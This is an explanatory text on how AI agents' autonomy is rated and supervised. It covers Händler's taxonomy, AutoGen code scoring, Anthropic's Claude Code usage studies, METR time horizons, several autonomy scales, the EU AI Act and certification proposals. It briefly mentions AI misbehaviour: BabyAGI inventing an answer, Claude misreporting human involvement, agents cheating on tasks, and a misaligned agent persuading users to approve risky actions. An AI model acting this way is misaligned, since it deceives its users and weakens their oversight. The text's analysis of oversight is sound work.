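Even after 20 runs without overstepping, the agent might still overstep in about one run in seven. Its owner should set limits based on what the agent could do, by lowering the card's limit to $1,500 and having the card company block purchases everywhere except bicycle shops.

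## Rating an agent from its code and from its use

An evaluator can rate an agent from its code, without running it, or from records of how people use it. The code and settings show which decisions the system leaves to the model. The records show how often people step in, which can be much more or much less often than the code suggests.

### Händler's twelve scores

Händler's taxonomy gives a system two scores on each of 12 aspects of its design. The autonomy score is 0 if the aspect is static (it follows the programmer's rules), 1 if it is adaptive (the model can adjust it within a framework the programmer set), and 2 if it is self-organising (the model works out its own approach). The second score, which Händler calls alignment, measures how far users can steer the system. It is 0 if users can't change anything, 1 if they can set preferences before a run, and 2 if they can also intervene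 during it. A system can score 2 on both if the model plans everything but the user can still change the plan.

Händler scored seven agent systems and, for contrast, Zapier, a service for automating routine jobs by specifying each step. He gave AutoGPT and BabyAGI identical scores. The two corrected columns below show how AutoGPT as of April 2023 and the first BabyAGI score on his criteria.

| Aspect (autonomy score) | Händler: AutoGPT and BabyAGI | Corrected: AutoGPT | Corrected: BabyAGI | Händler: Zapier |
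|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the goal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Assigning tasks to agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Combining results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Order of communication | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing prompts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Managing actions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Creating agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defining agents' roles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Using memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relations between agents | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
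| Adding resources | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Using resources | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The corrections are necessary because Händler describes AutoGPT as three agents that carry out, create and prioritize tasks, which is BabyAGI's structure. AutoGPT had no task queue, and its single model chose one command at a time. The model could also start and direct helper agents, so the three scores that concern other agents should be at least 1.

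BabyAGI's score for using resources is too high for the first version, which had no tools. Under Händler's own criteria, a system without resources is static. A score of 2 would suit the later versions that could search the web. With these changes, the two programs differ on four of the 12 aspects, and AutoGPT is more autonomous on all four.

Händler also gave both programs 0 for steering on every aspect. He thought AutoGPT's user could only allow or stop the next action, but the user could also type a comment, which went into the next prompt. AutoGPT therefore deserves a 2 for steering the agent's actions in the default setting and a 0 in continuous mode.

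Zapier scores 1 for steering on seven aspects but gets only one point for autonomy, which comes from an optional feature in which a model turns a goal into steps. Händler adds that Zapier does nothing until its users specify the steps, so its steering score partly measures how much planning they do themselves.

The 12 scores are better read as a profile than added up, because a total would hide mismatches between them. Händler warns that an agent that scores high for planning and low for resources may plan a step it cannot carry out. BabyAGI did this when it planned to check whether bicycle C was still on sale. Its model then made up an answer instead of stopping.

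Some scores distinguish the agents from Zapier but not from one another. All seven agent systems received a 2 for splitting up the goal, and none received a 2 for steering on any aspect. The taxonomy also leaves out initiative and self-improvement, as Händler acknowledges, so OpenClaw's scheduled turns would not affect its scores.

### Reading autonomy from settings

Cihon and colleagues rate five attributes, each as lower, middle or higher autonomy. They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, partly because many of its settings are easy to find in the code. For example, the setting "human_input_mode" can be "ALWAYS", "TERMINATE" or "NEVER".

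| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | Runs in a container, cut off from the host computer | Reaches both the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of steps | Flexible, with a limit | Flexible, without a limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
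| Observability | Explanations or displays for the user | Logs | No logs |

Cihon and colleagues group the first two attributes under impact and the other three under oversight. They scored ten applications built with AutoGen, including five of the most popular on GitHub and five others that they considered significant. Eight could run any code, and seven received the top score for working without human input. Only three had no limit on how long their agents could keep interacting.

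All ten applications kept some kind of log. According to the paper's text, none scored "lower" for observability, but in its table five scored "lower" and none scored "higher".

Code inspection is cheap, and it is safer than running an unfamiliar agent. It can also show how defaults influence applications. Most of the applications kept AutoGen's standard settings, but one, Composio, consistently overrode them so that its agents ran code outside the protective container. But inspection can't show how specific a user's goal will be or what an agent will do when something unexpected happens.

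### How well three raters agreed

Three researchers scored every application, and then settled on a consensus. To measure their agreement, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave the same score. If two raters choose "higher" and one chooses "middle", one of the three pairs agrees, so the observed agreement for that application is 0.33. Chance agreement is calculated by squaring each score's share of the ratings and adding the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

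Kappa was 0.64 overall, which is substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb. It was only 0.30 for actions, which is surprising because whether a program can run code seems like the easiest thing to look up. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so one setting may not show everything an agent can do.

There is also a mathematical reason. Suppose that pairs of raters agree 80% of the time. If they use the three scores equally often, chance agreement is 0.33. If 80% of their scores are "higher" and 20% are "middle", it is 0.68:

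```
scores evenly spread:   (0.80 - 0.33) / (1 - 0.33) = 0.70
scores mostly "higher": (0.80 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68) = 0.38
```

The raters agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is about half as large in the second. The published kappas allow a rough estimate of how often the researchers agreed, assuming that their individual scores were spread in the same way as the consensus scores.

| Attribute | Applications scored lower / middle / higher | Kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
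|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

By this estimate, the raters agreed almost as often about actions as about orchestration. They probably found observability the hardest attribute to rate, as they had to decide whether users could also learn anything from a log meant for developers. Ten applications are too few for precise figures, but anyone who uses the method should report raw agreement alongside kappa.

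Raters can also agree and be wrong. An AutoGen agent set to "ALWAYS" asks for human input after every step, but a programmer can add an automatic reply that lets it continue after a delay. Raters who looked only at the "ALWAYS" setting would agree that a human was in the loop, even if the agent could continue without one. Händler is his paper's only author and gives one set of scores, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

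### AutoGPT with and without approval

Cihon and colleagues did not score AutoGPT, but their scale is easy to apply to the April 2023 version. The table scores AutoGPT as if it runs directly on the user's computer. The last column scores the fixed bicycle workflow, assuming it also runs there and keeps a log.

| Attribute | AutoGPT, default | AutoGPT, continuous mode | Bicycle workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
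| Actions | Higher | Higher | Middle |
| Environment | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Orchestration | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Human in the loop | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Observability | Lower | Lower | Middle |

Continuous mode changes only one of AutoGPT's five scores, so it would raise their average only slightly, but it determines whether a person can stop a bad command before it runs. An evaluator should therefore report the five scores separately, with the settings they apply to.

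The workflow gets the top score for running without people, as AutoGPT does in continuous mode, even though a programmer made nearly all of the workflow's decisions. That attribute records whether people take part during a run, so it measures automation as much as autonomy. The orchestration attribute distinguishes the two systems because it concerns who or what determines the order of the steps.

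### How people use Claude Code

Measuring an agent in use requires records of many runs, which usually only its supplier has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude models. Its most detailed figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks its user to approve each action.

One measure is the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled.

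Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn without leaving any more decisions to the user. An agent can also spend half an hour running a slow test without deciding anything.

Approvals and interruptions say more about supervision:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
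| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Both figures rise with experience. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. An interruption is a weaker safeguard than an approval, since a harmful command may already have run.

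The agent can also return a decision to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). AutoGPT had no command for asking questions, so counting its questions would not have revealed when it needed help.

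To look beyond coding, Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool requests from other companies' systems. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex work (67% of requests) than for simple work (87%). These percentages for human involvement are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But some customers may review the results later, in a part of their system that Anthropic can't see.

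Claude also rated the autonomy of these requests from 1 to 10. Automated health checks on a "heartbeat" had one of the highest averages, 8.0. As with OpenClaw's heartbeat, the high rating could mean only that a timer started the run and nobody was present.

### Counting who made the decisions

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to the question of who decides. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions were about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

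On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the bicycle example, the user might decide to compare five models and rank them by range, while the agent would choose the searches and write the page.

The two percentages should stay separate, because a combined figure would depend on how many decisions of each kind the classifier happened to list:

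```
10 planning, 40 execution:  (7 + 8) / 50  = 30% by the user
40 planning, 10 execution:  (28 + 2) / 50 = 60% by the user
```

Each user message led to about ten actions on average. The number was about eight when users kept most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Users the classifier rated as experts got about 12 actions per message, compared with five for novices. A long run of actions can therefore result from a knowledgeable person's precise instructions rather than from the agent doing all the planning.

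The study is the best available evidence on how people and an agent divide decisions in ordinary work. But Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and Claude did the classifying. The sample also excludes runs without an interactive user, where the agent probably makes more of the decisions.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of how well agents complete long tasks is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

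METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on each task and checks for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

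```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

t = the time a human expert needs
h = the agent's 50% time horizon
b = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer
```

Suppose an agent has a horizon of five hours and b is 1. It succeeds on half of five-hour tasks, 80% of 75-minute tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks. For someone who needs reliable results, its 80% horizon of 75 minutes is a better guide than the five-hour horizon.

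An agent with a five-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work alone for five hours, since METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Its chance of success also varies among five-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

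In 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few very long tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

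Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new version in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress continued on tasks that a program can check, but the models did less well on work that required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

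Independent analyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Although both are tenfold increases, going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

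The time horizon measures capability rather than autonomy, since it doesn't record who made the decisions. But people use it to estimate how much autonomy an agent could handle. Anthropic contrasted the five-hour horizon of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code's longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, and concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

That comparison is weak evidence, because one figure is human working time and the other is the agent's running time. An agent that did five hours of human work in 40 minutes would be consistent with both figures. Anthropic acknowledges the difference and has better evidence. Turn length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually letting the agent do more. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025,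 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Caution may still be justified outside such settings. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that a horizon on tidy tasks is a poor basis for deciding how long to leave an agent alone with a messy one. Because the comparison uses projections, it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

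### When the code and the records disagree

A rating from code can be correct about the settings and wrong about what happens:

| Situation | Code alone suggests | Records show | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user approves every command without reading it | A person controls each action | Almost instant approvals and no refusals | Approval required but ineffective |
| A user turns off approval and watches the run | Nobody supervises | Interruptions and corrections | No approval, but active monitoring |
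| A program answers the approval requests | A person controls each action | Replies with no human input | No human approval |
| Staff check the results before using them | Nobody supervises | No human input during the run | Autonomous run with a later review |

The first situation is the hardest to detect. Anthropic's study counts approvals but doesn't show whether anyone read the commands. An evaluator who has the times of each request and reply can make a rough check. Suppose a user approves 50 commands, averaging 40 words each, and takes 1.5 seconds over each one. At four words a second:

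```
time needed to read them:  50 × 40 / 4 = 500 seconds
time taken:                50 × 1.5    =  75 seconds
```

The user can't have read more than about 15% of the text. Reading so little may be sensible if most of the commands are routine, such as rerunning a test. A lack of refusals is also ambiguous, because the agent may not have proposed anything bad.

A planted mistake gives clearer evidence. With the owner's agreement, the evaluator can work on a copy of the files and insert a few commands that the user ought to refuse, such as one to delete the saved bicycle prices. If the evaluator plants five commands and the user approves them all, the approval step provides little protection. Five trials are too few to show that it provides none, because by the formula for clean logs, the user might still refuse as many as 45% of such commands.

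Which rating to use depends on the decision. Someone setting limits before a first run should rely on the code and assume that the user will approve everything. Someone describing how an agent works in a particular office should start from the records of its use, and should note in the report if approval is required but nobody reads the requests. The rating from use should also be repeated, because a user who checks every action in the tenth session may have stopped by the hundredth.

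## Assigning a level of autonomy

A level of autonomy reduces an assessment to one number, which a buyer can put in a contract or a risk officer can compare with a limit. Researchers have published at least six scales, which often give the same system different numbers. AutoGPT in continuous mode is at the top of some scales and near the bottom of another. A level therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from and what that scale measures.

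### Levels by the user's role

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang rate an agent's autonomy by what its user still has to do. They define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

| Level | User's role | How the user and the agent divide the work | Examples from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
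| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on request and acts only with approval | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot's agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants to take a consequential step | SWE-agent, Devin |
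| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can read the logs and switch it off | Voyager |

Feng and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show that an agent's level of autonomy can change while its model, tools and computer stay the same. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent writes a plan, and the user can tell it to leave out the statistics until they have seen the research questions. At level 4, the agent shows the user a plan without asking for comments. At level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking the user anything.

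Lassiter and Bent also list a simpler scale from the OECD. At its four levels, a system only makes recommendations, acts only after a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement. For AutoGPT in continuous mode, this scale distinguishes a run that a user watches, ready to press Ctrl+C, from one left unattended. Feng and colleagues' scale puts both at level 5.

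### Levels adapted from driving automation

Engineers rate driving automation from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts these levels to AI agents, replacing the driver with a "principal", the person or group that directs the agent.

Lassiter and Bent summarise another scale, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. It describes the AI's role rather than the user's, and ties each role to the model's capability. More capable models make higher levels of autonomy practical, but a developer may still choose a lower one.

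| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system can act only as its principal dictates | No AI |
| 1 | It does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Tool: a person controls the task and automates routine parts of it |
| 2 | It does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take over | Consultant: the AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it |
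| 3 | It does most tasks, but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Collaborator: a person and the AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks |
| 4 | It does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it in others | Expert: the AI leads; a person gives feedback or does subtasks |
| 5 | It does all tasks without oversight or control | Agent: the AI is fully autonomous |

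Morris and colleagues call their top level "agent". The name is unfortunate because, as Lassiter and Bent point out, most AI agents are not fully autonomous and so do not reach that level.

### Levels by control of the program

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face rate a system by how much of the program's flow the model controls. The numbers in the table show only the order of the levels.

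| Level | Name | What the model's output determines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow; the code just prints or stores the output |
| 2 | Router | Which branch the program takes |
| 3 | Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs |
| 4 | Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether the program continues |
| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | What code there is to run, because the model writes new code and the program runs it |

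### Separate levels for capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil use two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval first.

| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for small, bounded tasks | Recognises patterns and returns results when called |
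| 2 | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | "Eyes on": the agent carries out multi-step tasks under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define |
| 4 | "Mind on": people set goals and constraints but don't approve steps | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | "Mind off": people set policies, and the agent decides within them | Runs an entire operation, monitors it and adapts |

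A system's permission level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. At A3, each action needs human approval, a way to reverse it, or some other protection against harm. The order of the first two permission levels is odd, because an agent at A1 carries out small tasks while one at A2 only gives advice. Promoting an agent from A1 to A2 can therefore take away its ability to act.

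Zheng and colleagues describe two systems whose autonomy level the company deliberately sets one below their capability level. The first looks for gaps in drilling data, diagnoses the cause and starts a repair job. They rate it C4 because it combines these steps to reach a goal, although each of its agents is only C3. The company limits it to A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

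### Five systems on every scale

Feng et al. and Zheng et al. both discuss coding agents in their papers. The other placements below apply the published definitions, and another evaluator might set some of them a level higher or lower. "AutoGPT" again means the 2023 program.

| System | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Morris and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
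|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C2, A2 |
| BabyAGI | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | C2, A2 |
| AutoGPT with approval | 1 to 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | C3, A3 |
| AutoGPT in continuous mode | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | C3, A4 |
| Current coding agent | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | C4, A3 or A4 |

Feng and colleagues' criteria give the bicycle workflow the highest level of autonomy, while everyone else's give it a low one. They count only the user's involvement, and the workflow's user has nothing to do once it starts. The programmer decided nearly everything, but did so beforehand and is not the user. Their description of level 5 mentions planning, which the workflow doesn't do, but level 5 is still the closest fit because every lower level gives the user a role. Feng and colleagues would probably accept this result, since they describe an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision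 as having low agency and high autonomy. In practice, their scale measures automation as well as autonomy.

BabyAGI is at the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, even though its model invented every task. The scale is based on program flow, and BabyAGI's code fixed the sequence of calls, so a new task had no effect on which function ran next. Such a scale does not count decisions that a model makes in plain language. On Morris and colleagues' scale, BabyAGI reaches level 4 because the model led the work and a person would have had to do anything that required more than writing.

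AutoGPT's default mode, in which the user approved every command, doesn't fit any of Feng and colleagues' levels well. The user is called an "approver" at level 4, but a level 4 agent asks for approval only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Approval before every action belongs to level 1, where the user also does the planning. AutoGPT's model planned for itself, as an agent does at level 3. On this scale, an agent gains control of the plan and freedom from approval together, but AutoGPT in its default mode had only control of the plan.

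Switching AutoGPT to continuous mode moves it to the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but doesn't change its level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction. Turning off user approval doesn't increase that capacity. Level 5 on their scale requires a system to be able to do all the tasks as well as run without oversight, and AutoGPT failed most of the tasks.

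Zheng and colleagues' two scales describe this case best. Of the systems in the table, only AutoGPT in continuous mode has more permission than its capability justifies, which fairly summarizes what went wrong in 2023.

The coding agent is at the highest level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, along with AutoGPT, because it writes and runs code. It stays at that level even if a person approves every command, since the level depends only on the model and the program. The definition in the text of their paper is narrower than the one in their table. It reserves "fully autonomous" for systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to one folder with no internet access.

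A scale from outside this group puts AutoGPT much lower. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has levels from 0 to 4, with fixed automation at 0 and "AutoGPT-class" agents at 1. To reach level 1, an agent must use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. The original BabyAGI had no tools, so it would not reach level 1. Level 3 has a similar name, "Baby AGI", but requires an agent to manage a project for at least 30 days.

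### Is autonomy a design choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weaker one can work alone on a small, well-defined job. AutoGPT is good evidence for this, since its continuous mode removed the approval step without changing the model.

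Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take the opposing view that autonomy rises with capability. They expect better reasoning to increase an agent's autonomy because the agent can get past some obstacles without human guidance. If the bicycle agent can't work out what a battery costs and has to ask its user, the user makes decisions that a more capable agent would have made itself.

The two sides are partly using "autonomy" to mean different things. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that some definitions concern the absence of human oversight, while others concern the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it, and it sets separate levels for each. A developer can reduce oversight by changing a setting, but can't give an agent new abilities that way.

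Even the amount of oversight is not entirely the developer's choice. In the WebShop test, Vicuna couldn't use the freedom it had because it couldn't format its replies correctly. A very capable agent can end up with more autonomy in practice than its developer intended. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

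Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy also brings capability back in. In what they call an assisted evaluation, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, T, it is at level 5. If not, a person or another AI system gives it the kind of help that a user gives at level 4, then at level 3, and so on until it reaches T. Suppose that an agent produces these invented results:

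| Help available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (level 5) | 55% |
| Approvals (level 4) | 70% |
| Preferences and expertise as well (level 3) | 85% |
| Shared planning and work as well (level 2) | 95% |

With the same design, the agent is at level 5 if T is 50%, level 3 if T is 80%, and level 2 if T is 90%. AutoGPT in continuous mode would drop below level 5 for almost any sensible T, since it correctly answered only 14.4% of the easiest GAIA questions.

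An assisted evaluation therefore measures how much help an agent needs, not how much freedom its design gives it. Both are worth knowing, but they should have different names. People often confuse them, since Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

The design-choice view is more useful for assigning a level, because someone about to run an agent unsupervised needs to know which of its decisions will take effect, including the bad ones. Capability matters more for deciding which level to allow, and Zheng and colleagues use it for that.

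### Can one number be enough?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system an "agentic profile" with four scores. Autonomy is one. Efficacy is how much the system can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters. Goal complexity rises from a single simple aim to many subgoals that the system must balance. Generality is the range of tasks it can do. They score four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
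|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude are both at autonomy level 3, but AlphaGo can only play Go, while Claude can operate a computer. An owner who knew only their level might supervise them in the same way.

The efficacy score combines the size of a system's effect with the kind of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present it as a grid, which works out as a sum:

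```
efficacy = effect + environment

effect:       1 minor, 2 intermediate, 3 comprehensive
environment:  0 simulated, 1 mediated by people, 2 physical

minor effect in the physical world:       1 + 2 = 3
comprehensive effect in a simulation:     3 + 0 = 3
```

A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. In a "mediated" environment, a person must act on the system's output, and in a "physical" one, the system handles objects itself. This leaves a gap in the grid, because an agent that buys a bicycle with a payment card fits neither description, even though it spends its owner's money. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the grid is a rough guide and needs more work.

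There are also good arguments for using one number. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk managers have to apply these ratings, and may use a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for describing progress in automated research on one scale instead of several overlapping ones. Its scale runs from ordinary calculation at level 0 to open-ended research without human intervention at level 5. The paper sensibly adds that the levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit.

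Some agents are hard to compare on a single scale. Cihon and colleagues ask which is more autonomous: an agent that needs approval after every mouse click, or one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. They suggest that the answer may depend on what kind of action requires approval. A user might have less influence by approving fifty mouse clicks than by approving the final purchase. Cihon and colleagues' code scores and Händler's grid avoid this problem by keeping the attributes separate.

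One number is adequate for comparing systems that do similar work in similar conditions, provided that everyone uses the same scale and records the settings. A company could rank its customer-service agents this way. For very different systems, or for a decision about one system's limits, the evaluator should add a short profile. For a bicycle agent with a payment card, it might read:

- **Level:** 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, with approval required for purchases.
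- **Self-direction:** chooses its own searches and decides when to stop.
- **Adaptability:** replaces unsuitable bicycles, but keeps no notes between runs.
- **Resource control:** can spend up to $1,500, at bicycle shops only.

### Choosing the right amount of oversight

Autonomy levels are mainly useful for deciding how closely people should supervise a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at their level 1, while an agent at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, reviewers first rate the system's capability, which determines the highest permission level they can consider. They then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

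The European Union's AI Act also connects autonomy with oversight, but does not use numbered levels. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act's introduction explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and the ability to operate without human intervention.

This is a very low threshold. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system meets it even if a person has to supply every input, as long as the system generates the output by itself. All five systems in the comparison would meet it, and so would a plain chatbot. The guidelines treat some autonomy as necessary for an AI system but learning after deployment as optional, because the Act specifies only that a system "may" adapt. The guidelines are not binding, and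 only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms, sets a much higher threshold. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* quotes the standard's definition, which requires a system to be able to change its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. Probably none of the five systems would qualify, because a person sets each one's goal. A contract that requires disclosure of any "autonomous" system could therefore cover all five or none, depending on which definition it uses.

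The level matters more for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Human oversight of these systems must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A company would conclude that a fixed workflow needs more oversight than a coding agent if it used Feng and colleagues' scale, and the opposite if it used Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Considering risk and context should prevent the worst mistakes, but the company still has to explain what its autonomy level measures.

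### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates for agents. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a particular model, prompts and tools, in a particular environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifying body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. This body could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company.

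Autonomy certificates would help developers who combine agents from different sources. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might hardly communicate and would be difficult to steer. Certificates could also improve safety tests. Suppose a test checks whether agents can earn money without help, and one agent passes while another fails only because it lacks a single approval. A pass-or-fail result makes the second agent look much safer, even though a user could give that approval with one click.

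The proposal would work best for a commercial agent whose supplier controls its settings. AutoGPT would have needed a level 5 certificate from the start, because any user could turn on continuous mode. That certificate would have been accurate, but it would not have described how the agent ran for the many users who kept the default setting. Anyone can also change open-source code, as the creator of ChaosGPT did, even after it has been certified.

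Agents that change themselves are even harder to certify. A developer must renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment change, although Feng and colleagues suggest a faster process for small updates. The later BabyAGI framework can write new functions while handling a request, so it could invalidate its own certificate before it finishes. A certifying body would have to approve limits on what such an agent can add, such as a ban on functions that send messages or spend money.

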